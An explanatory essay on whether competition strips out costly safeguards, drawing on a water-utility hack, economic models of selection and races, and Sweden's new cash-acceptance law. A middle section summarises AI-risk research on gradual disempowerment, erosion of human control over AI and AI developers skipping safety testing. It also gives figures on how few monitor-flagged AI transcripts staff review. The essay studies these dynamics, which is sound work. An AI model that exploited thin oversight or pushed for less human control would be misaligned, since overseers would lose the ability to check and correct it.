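# Does competition remove safeguards that are kept on purpose despite their cost?

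## The argument that competition removes costly safeguards

A manual fallback lets people do a task by hand, or with simpler equipment, when the automated system that normally does it fails. The water authority of Aliquippa, near Pittsburgh, used one in November 2023 after hackers whom US authorities describe as Iranian-backed shut down a device that regulates water pressure at one of its pumping stations. An alarm alerted the crews, who switched to manual operation, and the roughly 22,000 people the authority serves still had water as usual, according to WHYY's *Cybersecurity at water utilities a national concern after Pa. water authority hacked*.

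The device was a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer. *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023), a notice from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), explains that utilities use these controllers to turn pumps on and off, match chemical doses to water flow, collect data for compliance reports and raise alarms. When the controller is offline, people have to do those jobs, so the utility needs someone on shift who remembers how to do them and has working valves and gauges. Maintaining this backup costs money, and it produces nothing on days when the controller works.

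A *deliberately retained inefficiency* is an extra expense or a loss of speed that an organisation accepts on purpose to keep a safeguard. The safeguard can be a manual fallback like Aliquippa's, a waiting period, a person who must approve a step before the machine carries it out, or *redundancy*, meaning spare capacity or a second system that normal operation does not need, such as a standby pump. A hand valve that remains only because nobody has got round to taking it out does not count, and it will probably be removed at the next refit unless someone decides to pay to keep it.

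Fallbacks also differ in how much they cover. In November 2026, the University Hospital of Guadeloupe went back to pen and paper after a suspected ransomware attack but still had to postpone surgeries and suspend some cancer treatments (Antoniuk, 2026, *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital*).

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. When a town's pumps stop, households suffer most of the harm and the utility loses little money, so the utility may spend less on a fallback than the town would want. A *mandate* is a legal duty to keep a safeguard, with a penalty for dropping it. Advice is weaker than a mandate. In May 2026 CISA launched its CI Fortify initiative, asking operators of essential services to prepare to run while cut off from outside networks. The American Hospital Association (2026)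 told its members that this includes practising the move to manual systems in case isolation fails. In a note to clients, *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring points out that the initiative is not binding regulation but expects it to raise the standard in later insurance disputes and lawsuits.

### The argument in five steps

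The worry about such safeguards is that competition strips them out even where nearly everyone would prefer to keep them. It goes like this:

1. The safeguard costs its owner something every year, in wages, equipment or time.
2. Its benefit comes rarely and is hard to see. Suppose an automated system has a one-in-twenty chance of failing badly in any given year. Its owner then has about a 60 per cent chance of going ten years without needing the fallback, and through those ten years the accounts show only the expense.
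3. A rival drops the safeguard and gains. It can charge less, work faster or keep more profit.
4. The organisation that kept the safeguard copies the rival or shrinks. This is *selection*, the process by which low-cost actors grow while high-cost actors shrink, fail or copy them.
5. Since anyone who keeps the safeguard alone loses by it, only a rule that binds all the rivals at once can stop the process.

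Even if every manager knows exactly what the fallback is worth, they may drop it because they would otherwise lose the business to a competitor that already has. But the steps can fail in several places. The fallback's benefit, though rare, may be large enough to repay the owner for the yearly cost. Customers who know about the fallback may pay extra for it, or dropping it may save so little that nobody changes supplier. Many organisations also have no close rival. Formal models of competition describe how these quantities trade off, while the five steps only describe what happens when the cost is large enough and the owner's reward is small enough.

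### Where AI researchers use it

Researchers who study the risks of AI apply this reasoning to human oversight, which is slow and expensive compared with the systems it checks. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued that people could lose their influence over economies, cultures and states without any sudden takeover, because machines become the more competitive option in one role after another. They expect that a company that keeps strict human oversight would probably fall well behind companies that hand substantial control to AI, perhaps too far behind to compete. They expect much the same for states that rely on people for defence or regulation. They also describe an effect that the five steps leave out, which they call anticipatory disinvestment. Firms that expect to automate a task have less reason to train people for it, so human skill declines before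 the machine arrives, which makes the machine look more necessary. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), a legal paper, applies a similar test to company boards, arguing that human oversight remains essential as long as humans are at least competitive at the job, including monitoring.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, which is mostly about deterrence between states, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) briefly discuss what they call erosion of control. They too begin with competitors outpacing anyone who refuses to let AI guide decisions, but they are particularly concerned that people will be unable to take control back. AI-run operations move so fast that only more AI can keep up, so people hand over more of the critical decisions and lose the skills they would need to take command again. Eventually infrastructure and markets depend on AI so heavily that people would lose their livelihoods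 if it were switched off. On this account, people lose control through a series of small, sensible-looking choices that each save some time or money, without anyone ever deciding to give it up.

This is where the hand-operated pump becomes relevant to AI. An off switch is of little use unless something else can do the work once somebody has pressed it. People who can still run the water or the power grid by hand do not depend on the AI systems that normally run them, and they can afford to switch those systems off when something goes wrong. People who can't must put up with whatever the systems do, or go without. Operators are already putting AI into such places. In December 2025 agencies from seven countries issued CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), and the risks that CISA and its partners name include process models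 that drift over time and bypasses of safety processes. (A fallback does much less about the wider loss of economic and political influence that most concerns Kulveit and colleagues. It protects against dependence on a particular system.)

A more recent version of the argument concerns AI companies. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, argue that as AI agents take over AI research, the steps people still perform become bottlenecks that are increasingly costly to keep. In a hypothetical ten-hour job that includes an hour of human review, skipping the review saves a tenth of the time. If machines do the other nine hours of work a hundred times faster, that work takes about five and a half minutes. The hour-long review is then over 90 per cent of the total, and a rival who skips it finishes in about a twelfth of the time.

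Pistillo and colleagues also collect figures on how little AI activity people still check. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and staff review about 50 of them. Humans still make the consequential decisions to go ahead or stop. These figures don't measure the effect of competition, because staff at a company with some 30,000 agents at work couldn't read everything even if the company had no competitors.

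*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the same argument about armed forces. It argues that commanders who compare human operators with faster and possibly cheaper AI will replace the humans, and that the best treaty might, oddly, be one in which each state insists that its adversaries keep human control.

The argument so far rests on reasoning about incentives. In their passages on competition, neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of a firm that lost its market because it kept human oversight, and Hendrycks and colleagues write with much more certainty than this lack of examples justifies. The lack is not a fatal objection to a forecast about a technology that is still arriving, but better evidence has to come from industries where competition has had years to affect costly safeguards.

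### Three claims, often made in one breath

The argument combines three claims: safeguards decay, competition causes the decay, and only a universal mandate prevents it. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

Finding out whether safeguards decay requires counting, for example, how many water utilities can run their pumps by hand today and how many could twenty years ago. The answer may well differ between safeguards. People who look for examples will find the safeguards that vanished more memorable than those that remained.

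Attributing the loss of safeguards to competition requires comparing organisations that have rivals with organisations that don't. Water utilities complicate the argument because a town's water authority is normally the only body that can pipe water to its houses, so it can't lose customers to a cheaper rival. Yet WHYY notes that not every authority has a built-in manual backup, though some may never have had one. WHYY attributes the sector's weak cybersecurity to a shortage of money and expertise, with ageing pipes and residents' concerns about rate increases taking priority. If the same is true of manual backups, tight budgets can lead to the loss of safeguards about as readily as competition can.

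The claim about mandates is the strongest of the three because it includes the word "only". A single safeguard that lasts in a competitive market without a law requiring it is enough to refute the claim, whether it lasts because of an insurer, a customer or the owner's own good sense. Liability could also keep safeguards in place. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes an externality in which a firm that deploys unverified AI agents keeps the gains while everyone else carries the risk. The paper proposes liability rules that make firms bear the cost of rare disasters, so that reckless firms do not outcompete careful ones. Such rules would apply to all competitors without requiring any particular safeguard.

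A mandate may also fail. Kulveit and colleagues include mandatory human oversight among their possible remedies, but they expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. They argue that the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and that if only some countries adopt it, the most powerful economies may be the ones where people have the least say. A mandate can also be withdrawn before it has had time to work. In March 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed that states audit the cybersecurity of water systems, though the rule did not cover manual backups. Three states sued, a federal appeals court suspended the rule, and the agency withdrew it that October.

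"Universal" here means that the rule applies to all of an organisation's actual rivals. A rule for bakeries need only cover those in the same town, but a rule for shipping lines must also cover foreign lines that carry the same cargo.

### Losing the skill without any rival

Safeguards can also decay without competition. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that using automation erodes the abilities a person needs to supervise it. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation" in which the operator gets less practice as the machine does more, and so is least prepared at the rare moment when the machine fails. Attention fades too, and someone who approves one request after another from an AI agent stops looking closely at them. The position paper reviews other people's studies and reports no experiment of its own,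 and some of the evidence on AI agents is early. But the mechanism is old, and it should apply equally in a monopoly, a ministry or a crowded market.

If competition removes safeguards, they should disappear where competition is strong and survive where it is weak, and someone should have decided to remove them, for example by cutting a post or selling equipment. If disuse is the cause, a fallback can seem intact, with the valve, the binder and the job title all still there, but fail when it is needed because nobody has turned the valve in eight years.

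They also need different remedies. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, that employers rotate staff between assisted and unassisted work, and that they plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. An organisation can do all of this without waiting for its rivals. A law that only required a fallback to exist would not address lost skill, though one that required drills might.

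In practice the two causes probably reinforce each other. Drills take working hours, and a firm facing strong competition will be tempted to cut them first, since outsiders can't tell whether it still runs them. Catalini and colleagues describe a similar mixture, in which automating entry-level work saves money now but removes the routine tasks through which juniors would have become the experts who check the machines later.

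### Five questions to ask of any safeguard

Five questions help to tell these explanations apart in a particular case.

1. Who pays for the safeguard? An owner who pays alone has to recover the cost in prices that a rival can undercut. Aliquippa's authority can pass it on to residents who have no other supplier, if they will stand for the increase.
2. Who suffers if it is missing? Where the harm falls mostly on outsiders, the owner has too little reason to keep the safeguard even with no rival in the market.
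3. Can buyers see it? Tap water tastes the same whether or not the pumping station has a hand valve. Unless somebody inspects and certifies the fallback, customers cannot reward the supplier who keeps it.
4. Can rivals escape the rule? They might move abroad, or serve the same customers from a place where the rule does not apply, or comply on paper only.
5. What kept the safeguard, or restored it? It could be a law, an insurer, a paying customer, a recent disaster or plain habit. For Aliquippa the answer is not obvious. The authority's existing plant dates from the 1930s, so its ability to work by hand may be an inheritance as much as a policy. When the hackers struck, the authority was building a new plant for $18.5 million, and a better test of its intentions is whether anyone pays to put hand controls in that one.

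## When economic models predict that a safeguard is dropped or kept

The water authority and its ratepayers can decide whether Aliquippa's new plant gets hand controls, because no rival can take the authority's customers. A firm with competitors has to consider a safeguard's *net disadvantage*, which is its cost minus everything it brings in. The net disadvantage determines whether competition removes the safeguard and strongly affects how fast.

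### A model with made-up numbers

The model below uses round numbers to illustrate how the quantities interact. Nobody has fitted it to a real industry.

Imagine an industry in which firms differ in one respect. Some of them, the keepers, pay for a safeguard that the others have dropped. A keeper's net disadvantage is

g = r − e·p·L − w − d − f

Here p is the chance of a disaster in any one year and e is the share of the damage that the firm itself bears. The other terms are fractions of the firm's yearly cost:

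- r is the cost of the safeguard.
- L is the total loss when disaster strikes a firm without the safeguard, so e·p·L is the loss that a keeper spares itself in an average year.
- w is the extra price that customers pay for the safeguard.
- d is the insurer's discount.
- f is the penalty a firm can expect for dropping the safeguard, meaning the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

The keepers' share of the market, s, then changes at the rate

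ds/dt = −b·g·s(1 − s)

where b is the speed at which a cost advantage turns into market share, whether because cheap firms expand, expensive ones close or managers copy their rivals. The equation looks simpler in terms of odds: ln(s/(1 − s)), the logarithm of the keepers' share divided by everybody else's, falls by b·g every year. For keepers to go from 90 per cent of the market to 10 per cent, their odds have to fall from 9 to 1/9, which is a drop of about 4.4 in the logarithm.

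In this example, b is 5, p is 2 per cent and L is 50 per cent. The firm bears the whole loss (e = 1), and customers, insurers and regulators contribute nothing. A firm that keeps the safeguard therefore avoids an average loss of 1 per cent a year. The table shows the results for a cheap safeguard and an expensive one, and for the cheap one when other people start to pay for it.

| Case | Cost r | Owner's gains | Net disadvantage g | Result |
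|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap safeguard | 3% | 1% | 2% | Keepers fall from 90% to 10% in about 44 years |
| Expensive safeguard | 30% | 1% | 29% | The same fall takes about 3 years |
| Cheap, with w = 1%, d = 0.5%, f = 1% | 3% | 3.5% | −0.5% | Keepers slowly gain share |
| Cheap, with f = 5% | 3% | 6% | −3% | Keepers rise from 10% to 90% in about 29 years |

As with human review at AI companies, a safeguard can become relatively expensive without costing a penny more. Suppose a firm spends 3 on a manual fallback and 97 on everything else, and automation cuts the 97 to 7. The fallback is now 30 per cent of the total. (If a disaster still costs 50, that loss has grown relative to the firm's costs too, so g is 20 per cent rather than 29, and the keepers last a little over four years.)

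In the formula, a euro from a customer or an insurer counts as much as a euro of expected fines, so a mandate is needed only where customers and insurers will not pay enough. Insurers offer lower premiums for some safeguards, and some stock traders choose an exchange that is deliberately slow. A mandate also needs an expected fine large enough to make compliance worthwhile. If inspectors visit one firm in ten each year, the fine must be half a year's costs for the expected penalty to equal 5 per cent of annual costs.

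In the table's top row, the safeguard costs 3 per cent a year and prevents an average loss of 1 per cent, so losing it does no net harm. If a disaster did eight times as much damage and outsiders bore seven eighths of it, the firm's own loss would still be 50 per cent of its yearly cost, so g would still be 2 per cent and the keepers would still take 44 years to disappear. Competition would therefore remove the safeguard even though it would now prevent an average loss of 8 per cent at a cost of 3 per cent.

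Even a safeguard that repays its owner can lose ground for a long time. Let the firm's own loss from a disaster be twice its yearly cost. Keeping the safeguard now saves 4 per cent a year on average for a cost of 3, and keepers ought to win. But nobody collects the 4 per cent in a quiet year. At p = 2 per cent, the chance of ten years without a disaster is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times, or 82 per cent. If a single event, such as a storm or a faulty software update, would hit all the firms together, then the whole industry has an 82 per cent chance of a quiet decade, during which keepers shrink from 90 per cent of the market to about 67. There is roughly an even chance that the disaster takes more than 34 years to arrive, by which time keepers would have about 5 per cent. The managers who dropped the safeguard would have looked right for most of their careers. (Where disasters strike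 firms one at a time, the industry learns faster. Among a hundred firms, about two would have one each year, and the rest could watch.)

### Real markets select slowly

The value of b is a guess, and research on productivity suggests that firms can survive with handicaps far larger than 3 per cent. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson 2010) surveys studies of how much output businesses get from the same measured inputs. In the average narrowly defined US manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile makes 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th. Syverson's *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences* (2012) gives saw-blade manufacturing as an example of such an industry. In China and India, Hsieh and Klenow found average ratios above five to one. The gaps also persist, and a plant that is 10 per cent ahead of its industry this year will typically still be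 6 to 8 per cent ahead next year.

Syverson reports that more productive businesses are more likely to survive in virtually every country, period and industry that economists have examined. But if a plant can stay open while making little more than half of what a competitor makes from the same inputs, a 3 per cent safeguard will seldom determine whether it survives. Most studies measure output by revenue, which partly depends on a firm's power to set prices, so some of this productivity gap may come from measurement. But studies that count physical output find even wider gaps.

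Those figures show how long weak firms survive, but copying may go much faster. It is easier for a manager to cancel a night crew of manual operators because a rival has stopped paying for one than to find out what makes a rival more productive and learn to do it. A safeguard could therefore vanish from an industry in a few budget rounds without any bankruptcies, and 44 years may be far too long an estimate wherever managers know what their competitors have cut.

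### Owners who would rather keep it

The selection model does not allow for an owner who pays for a safeguard out of conviction. Economists disagree about whether competition gradually weakens such convictions.

In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) treats ethical conduct as something people buy more of when they are richer. For example, a firm that hires children has lower costs and can cut its prices. Its competitors must then hire children too or go out of business. In less extreme cases, their profits fall and they become less willing to spend money on ethical conduct, even if they are no greedier than before. By the same reasoning, an owner with comfortable profits might keep a standby crew and then dismiss it during a price war.

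Shleifer doubts most of the remedies. Shoppers want cheap shoes, and most do not care who made them. Moral persuasion works best on those with money to spare, such as Nike or the wealthiest universities, and governments often fail when they try to curb cost-cutting competition, particularly where enforcement is weak. He is still optimistic, because competition makes societies richer, and richer societies are willing to pay more for ethical conduct, both as private buyers and through government enforcement. In the selection model, growth would raise w and f.

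That may well be right over a century, but a price war cuts the owner's income this year, while growth takes decades to raise what customers and voters will pay. By then, the people who could work the manual fallback may have retired. Shleifer's paper is also a short essay based on examples, and it does not measure how owners' scruples change with their incomes.

Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, reach a very different result. In their model each supplier chooses a price and a level of ethical conduct, a. Conduct affects the cost of making each unit, c(a), and it may inconvenience the customer by an amount φ(a). It also does some good to the world, W(a), to which the owner gives a weight α relative to profit. The owner's best choice satisfies

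α·W′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

where the primes stand for the effect of behaving slightly better. The left side is how much the owner values that improvement on each unit sold, and the right side is what it costs the firm and its customer. The number of rivals appears nowhere, and neither does the readiness of customers to switch. Competition is therefore irrelevant to how ethically each supplier behaves.

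Competition affects an owner's incentive to behave scrupulously in two opposing ways. When customers switch easily, a scrupulous supplier loses more of them. But competition also reduces the profit on each customer, so each loss matters less to the owner compared with the good that the scruples do. The two effects cancel exactly if owners care about harm in proportion to how much they sell, are free to change their prices, and face a cost of behaving well that grows in proportion to output.

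The assumption that a safeguard's cost rises in proportion to output looks doubtful for many safeguards. Having a person check every payment costs about twice as much when there are twice as many payments, but a standby control room costs about the same whether the plant serves 10,000 households or 100,000. Dewatripont and Tirole's more general formula divides such a cost by the firm's output, so if new competitors leave each firm with fewer customers, the control room costs more per sale and the owner will choose less of the safeguard.

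Price competition may not protect safeguards in two cases. The first is when a regulator fixes the price, so firms compete through their conduct instead. If customers benefit from lax conduct, as a patient does who wants a false sick note, more competition then lowers standards. The second involves non-profits and unusually ethical owners, who may already charge no more than their costs and so have no profit left to give up. Dewatripont and Tirole show that under intense competition for customers who prefer lax conduct, these suppliers end up behaving like the least ethical for-profit firm in the market. A single such firm can have this effect when it enters an industry made up entirely of non-profits. The safeguards most at risk are therefore those that go well beyond what rivals provide.

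The evidence for these predictions is suggestive at best. Dewatripont and Tirole cite Arnould and colleagues, who found that non-profit hospitals facing more for-profit competitors tied managers' pay and jobs more closely to financial results. This finding does not show whether patients' care changed. Dewatripont and Tirole also cite a laboratory market in which Bartling and colleagues let sellers set prices and choose between a clean product and a cheaper, polluting one. As the irrelevance result predicts, more competition did not reduce the sellers' concern for outsiders. In an experiment by Falk and colleagues, participants had no price to adjust. Each could take ten euros or give it up to save a mouse, and many more took the money when saving the mouse also required seven other people to give up theirs.

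Dewatripont and Tirole disagree with Shleifer because they hold α fixed, so an owner who grows poorer is no less scrupulous. In Shleifer's account, owners become less scrupulous as their profits fall. The irrelevance result also covers only how each supplier behaves, so every owner could keep its standards unchanged while buyers move to the owners with the lowest standards.

### Cuts that customers cannot see

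Buyers often don't know whether a backup exists. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) models this kind of hidden behaviour, with financial firms in mind. Firms set prices, customers pick a firm, and each firm then secretly decides how much to cheat. A regulator may find proof and take a share of the profits. Cheating brings in money but troubles the owner's conscience. Both effects grow with the number of customers, as does the expected penalty, which also grows with the profit on each customer.

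It follows that the penalty deters less when margins are thin. In what Thanassoulis calls a mass market, new competitors force prices down, margins shrink and cheating increases. In a niche market, firms respond to new competitors by raising prices for the loyal customers who remain, so margins grow and cheating decreases. The result is the same if the regulator bases fines on revenue. For the selection model this means that f is not a constant: in a mass market, the same law protects a safeguard less as competition intensifies. (The comparison only works where a law or contract requires the safeguard. Dropping an optional backup is no offence.)

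Thanassoulis obtains these results for choices that people reason through coolly. For acts that provoke instinctive disgust, he assumes that an owner who cheats at all feels a fixed amount of guilt, however much they cheat. In markets with many small firms, no owner then cheats, because none would gain enough to outweigh the guilt. Managers probably reason coolly about removing a backup, because they see no victim when they approve it.

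He points to studies in which more competition was associated with laxer vehicle testing in the United States and with more fake online reviews. Vehicle testing is the closer parallel, since the customer wants a pass and other people bear part of the risk. But studies of industrial pollution and manipulated earnings found the most misconduct at moderate levels of competition, so more competition doesn't always mean fewer safeguards. Thanassoulis also finds that good conduct can spread. When one of two firms in a mass market becomes more ethical, it raises its prices, which lets its rival raise prices too. The rival then cheats less because it has a larger profit margin to lose.

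### Races to be first

In the selection model, customers move gradually from one firm to another. Developers of a new technology may instead compete for a prize that goes mostly to whoever arrives first. Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, defines *competitive pressure* in a way that suits such contests, as the slope of the curve that relates an actor's chance of winning to its investment in winning, while its rivals' investment stays the same. The slope is flat in a lottery, because effort makes no difference, and for a competitor who is hopelessly behind or comfortably ahead. When competitors are nearly tied, the slope can be very steep, and they will then give up other things they value, including their own safety, for a slightly better chance of winning.

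So the number of rivals is a poor guide to how much pressure each one faces to drop a safeguard. Two evenly matched developers may face more pressure than twenty with a clear leader.

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that can each release an AI system immediately or, as a safeguard, test it internally for one period first. An early release wins customers who stay even if the rival arrives later. It also reveals whether the system is dangerous. If it is, the firm pays for part of the harm and withdraws the system.

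In a made-up example of how their formulas work, a safe system earns 1 per period for a firm that has the whole market. There is a 20 per cent chance that both firms' systems share a dangerous flaw, which would cost a firm with the whole market 5 and which testing would certainly reveal. A firm that releases first keeps 80 per cent of the market. If both firms test, each can expect to earn 0.40. If only one skips the tests, it can expect to earn 0.44 and its rival 0.16. If both skip them, each can expect to earn 0.30. Each firm therefore expects to earn more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, but if both skip them, both expect to earn less than if both had tested.

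This is a *race to the bottom*, in which each actor lowers its standard because others have lowered theirs or may be about to. Whether it happens depends heavily on the early firm's advantage. If that firm keeps only 70 per cent of the market, each firm does what it expects the other to do, so there are two stable outcomes, one where both test and one where both rush. If it keeps 60 per cent, both firms test.

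Choi and colleagues also find that competition can slow firms down. If internal tests are poor and the two firms' systems are similar, each firm may wait for its rival to discover the danger. To discourage a race, they would match liability to the harm that firms impose on others, after allowing for the benefits that customers receive without paying for them. Liability alone does not remove the reward for being first, so they think direct regulation may also be justified. Their main model leaves out price competition and assumes that a firm can withdraw a dangerous system after one period, which is optimistic for the worst accidents.

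*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

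Giving each firm more resources can make AGI safer below the critical number, but adds to the danger above it. The fixed pool is a strong assumption, because new AI companies usually bring new investors. More hopefully, the model also implies that a firm acting alone does not necessarily lose. If one company can convince the others that it will go slower, they should slow down too, because they have less to fear from being second. Convincing them is difficult, since a rival cannot easily check how much a laboratory spends on safety.

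The number of firms also affects e, the share of the harm that each one bears. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model this for layoffs in *The AI Layoff Trap*. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, but each of N equal firms loses only one Nth of the spending its own layoffs destroy. A monopolist loses all of it, so it takes the loss fully into account. Voluntary agreements among the firms fail because each gains by automating further whatever the others do. A tax equal to the loss each firm ignores solves the problem. The same arithmetic applies to any accident that damages trust in a whole industry. Each firm bears half of that damage if there are two equal firms and 5 per cent if there are twenty.

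### Why states are different

Unlike a firm, a country that spends 3 per cent too much on reserves does not lose customers to its neighbours. States are few, they seldom suffer a decisive defeat, and they hardly ever disappear. In peacetime there is therefore barely any selection among them in the strict sense, where actors with higher costs shrink or disappear. The model's smooth curve also makes little sense for five or six great powers, because one government's decision can change the overall result.

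States do copy one another, however. Armed forces study their rivals and adopt what seems to work, often guessing at what the rival really has. Since wars between major powers are rare, decades may pass before anyone learns whether it was wise to copy a rival in cutting a safeguard. The officials who cut it will probably have left office by then. If the risk of disaster is 2 per cent a year, a minister who serves four years has a 92 per cent chance of leaving before it happens.

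No authority stands above states to fine them, so f is only as large as other states are willing to make it. But a state has a reason to keep its backups that a shop or a factory usually lacks, which is that its rival may attack precisely where a safeguard is missing. For a firm worried about storms, p is the same whether or not it owns a generator. For a state that has scrapped the manual controls in its power grid, p rises once an adversary finds out. If the yearly chance of disaster goes from 2 per cent to 10, the cheap safeguard in the table prevents an average loss of 5 per cent for a cost of 3, and the state does better to keep it. (Firms that hackers target are in a similar position, as Aliquippa's water authority discovered.)

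Military competition should tend to preserve the backups that help a country withstand an attack and erode the checks that slow down its weapons. An adversary gains nothing by shutting down a grid that engineers can restart by hand, but it may gain a great deal by firing while the other side waits for a human to approve the shot. The strength of each effect depends on what officials believe about the slope, which they have to judge without seeing which safeguards their rivals have given up.

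## Cash in Sweden, dropped by shops and then required by law

A banknote changes hands without electricity, a phone signal or a bank's computer. Nearly every Swedish shop used to have this fallback, and within about fifteen years most customers stopped using it. In September 2025 the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, asked people how they had paid for their latest purchase in a shop. Five per cent had used cash, according to the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026), compared with 10 per cent in 2023 and 40 per cent fifteen years ago. (The Swedish government puts the 2010 figure at one purchase in four, so the starting point is uncertain.)

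The amount of cash in circulation has fallen more slowly, because it includes notes that people keep at home. It has almost halved since 2008, RTÉ reported in *Cash returns to Sweden in case of emergency*. In 2025 it was 56 billion kronor (about €5.2 billion), according to the Riksbank's *Annual Report 2025*.

Cash accounts for only 2 per cent of people's most recent shop purchases in Norway and 8 per cent in Denmark. Swedish decisions alone can hardly explain the decline when cash use is so low in Sweden, Norway and Denmark, and another reason is that cards and phones are easier to use.

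### Each shop that leaves raises the cost for the others

A shop that accepts cash has to keep change in the till, count the takings and get them to a bank, and the expense hardly depends on how many customers pay in cash. In a hypothetical example, a shop handles 10,000 purchases a month and spends 3,000 kronor a month on these tasks. If 40 per cent of purchases are in cash, each cash payment costs the shop 0.75 kronor. If the share falls to 5 per cent, the cost per cash payment rises to 6 kronor.

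Shops also share some of these costs with their neighbours. A security van's round costs about as much for fifteen shops as for twenty, so if five of the twenty stop taking cash, the other fifteen must each pay a third more. Banks have the same problem with cash machines. According to the Swedish Bankers' Association's *Bank and finance statistics 2025*, the number of machines fell by 5 per cent between 2023 and 2024, from 2,049 to 1,947, while transactions fell by 8 per cent, from 50 million to 46 million. The average machine therefore handled fewer transactions.

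Other services shrank much faster. Regeringen's *Åtgärder för att stärka kontanternas funktionssätt* (2026), the Swedish government's bill for a new cash law, reports that the number of bank counters where firms could pay in their takings fell by about 85 per cent between 2017 and 2024. A single company, Loomis, now does practically all the commercial collection of takings and supplies nearly all the change. About one in three people who have wanted to pay cash in a shop have been refused. People who expect a refusal have less reason to carry notes, which leaves the shops that still accept them with even fewer cash customers.

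In the previous section's selection model, a safeguard's cost, r, was fixed. For cash, r rises for the remaining shops as others stop accepting it, so a slow decline can speed up. A shop that stops accepting cash has no reason to consider the extra cost it puts on the others, and that cost is an externality even in a year without an emergency.

It is less clear how much competition led shops to stop taking cash. In a Riksbank survey, small firms that had stopped taking it said their main reason was the security risk, followed by the time it takes to handle cash and the difficulty of depositing it. Competition may have made owners keener to save that time, but nothing in the survey suggests that cash-free rivals were undercutting them.

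Most grocers kept accepting cash without any law requiring it. *Är kontantdöden nära?* (Zabielski 2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 300 retailers by the trade federation Svensk Handel, in which 95 per cent of grocers accepted cash, the same share as in 2020. Among other shops the share had fallen from 88 to 75 per cent. Firms give customer demand as their most important reason for accepting cash, so grocers probably still had enough customers who wanted to pay that way. Slightly less than a decade ago, two thirds of retailers said they would stop taking cash by 2030, but in the April survey 78 per cent expected never to stop.

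### Who pays to be ready for an emergency

Until July 2026, a Swedish shop could refuse cash by putting up a sign. Notes and coins are legal tender, but freedom of contract let most businesses choose which payments they accepted, as the Riksbank explains in *Can shops refuse to accept cash?*

Shops did have some reason to keep accepting cash. It lets them go on selling when their internet connection fails, and many firms mention readiness for crisis or war as one of their reasons for accepting it. But one shop accepting cash helps little in a national emergency if its customers have no notes at home, the cash machines are empty and cash deliveries have stopped. And if a whole town can buy food during a week without card payments, most of the benefit goes to the residents, while each shop earns only its usual margin because it can't charge for that wider benefit. The Riksbank likewise warns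 that without government involvement the payment system may be too weak to withstand disruption.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made such an emergency easier to imagine. The share of Swedes who disliked the decline of cash rose from 36 per cent in 2022 to 44 per cent in 2023, and the Riksbank thinks the invasion may be part of the reason. In January 2024 the government ordered an inquiry into cash. In March 2026 the Riksbank advised households to keep about 1,000 kronor at home for each adult, roughly enough for a week's essentials. Military threats have led governments to restore other neglected safeguards, including some backups to satellite navigation.

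The invasion was only part of the cause. Sweden had already required its largest banks to provide some cash services from January 2021, a year before the war. The government also wanted to help people who cannot use digital payments, many of them elderly, a reason that applies even without a threat of war.

### What the law requires

Since 1 July 2026, *Lag om skyldighet för livsmedelsbutiker och apotek att ta emot kontant betalning* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026) has required food shops and pharmacies with a staffed till to accept cash for everything they sell there. The duty covers payments of up to 5,920 kronor in 2026, a tenth of an official index figure called the "price base amount". Nobody has to accept more than 25 coins at once.

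The law exempts kiosks, petrol station shops, wholesalers and shops that have only self-checkout. A shop may also refuse cash if it cannot keep its staff safe, or if the cost of handling cash would force it to close. It may refuse an individual cash payment for an acceptable reason, such as a full till or suspected money laundering.

Each shop decides whether an exception applies. No authority supervises the duty, there is no fine for breaking it, and a customer whose cash is refused cannot sue. The Council on Legislation, a panel of senior judges that examines bills, called the shop law unnecessary, because shops already took cash, and also ineffective. The government answered that it wanted to act before acceptance fell, since restoring cash later would cost shops more than keeping it. Because costs rise as shops stop accepting cash, that is a reasonable defence of the law's necessity,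 but it does little to show that the law would be effective. Without a penalty, the shop law is hardly a mandate, and its f in the selection model is zero. The Green Party asked for a plan for supervision and sanctions in its motion *med anledning av prop. 2025/26:199 Åtgärder för att stärka kontanternas funktionssätt*.

Banks face a stricter regime, set out in Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (2010:751) om betaltjänster* (2026). It applies to the six that hold more than 70 billion kronor in deposits. They must provide places to withdraw cash and places to deposit it, for consumers as well as firms. At most 0.3 per cent of the population may live more than 25 kilometres by road from a withdrawal point, and at most 1.22 per cent that far from a deposit point. If a bank falls short and ignores an order to put things right, it pays a fee:

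fee = people without adequate access × (the bank's deposits ÷ the average for the banks covered) × 5,000 kronor

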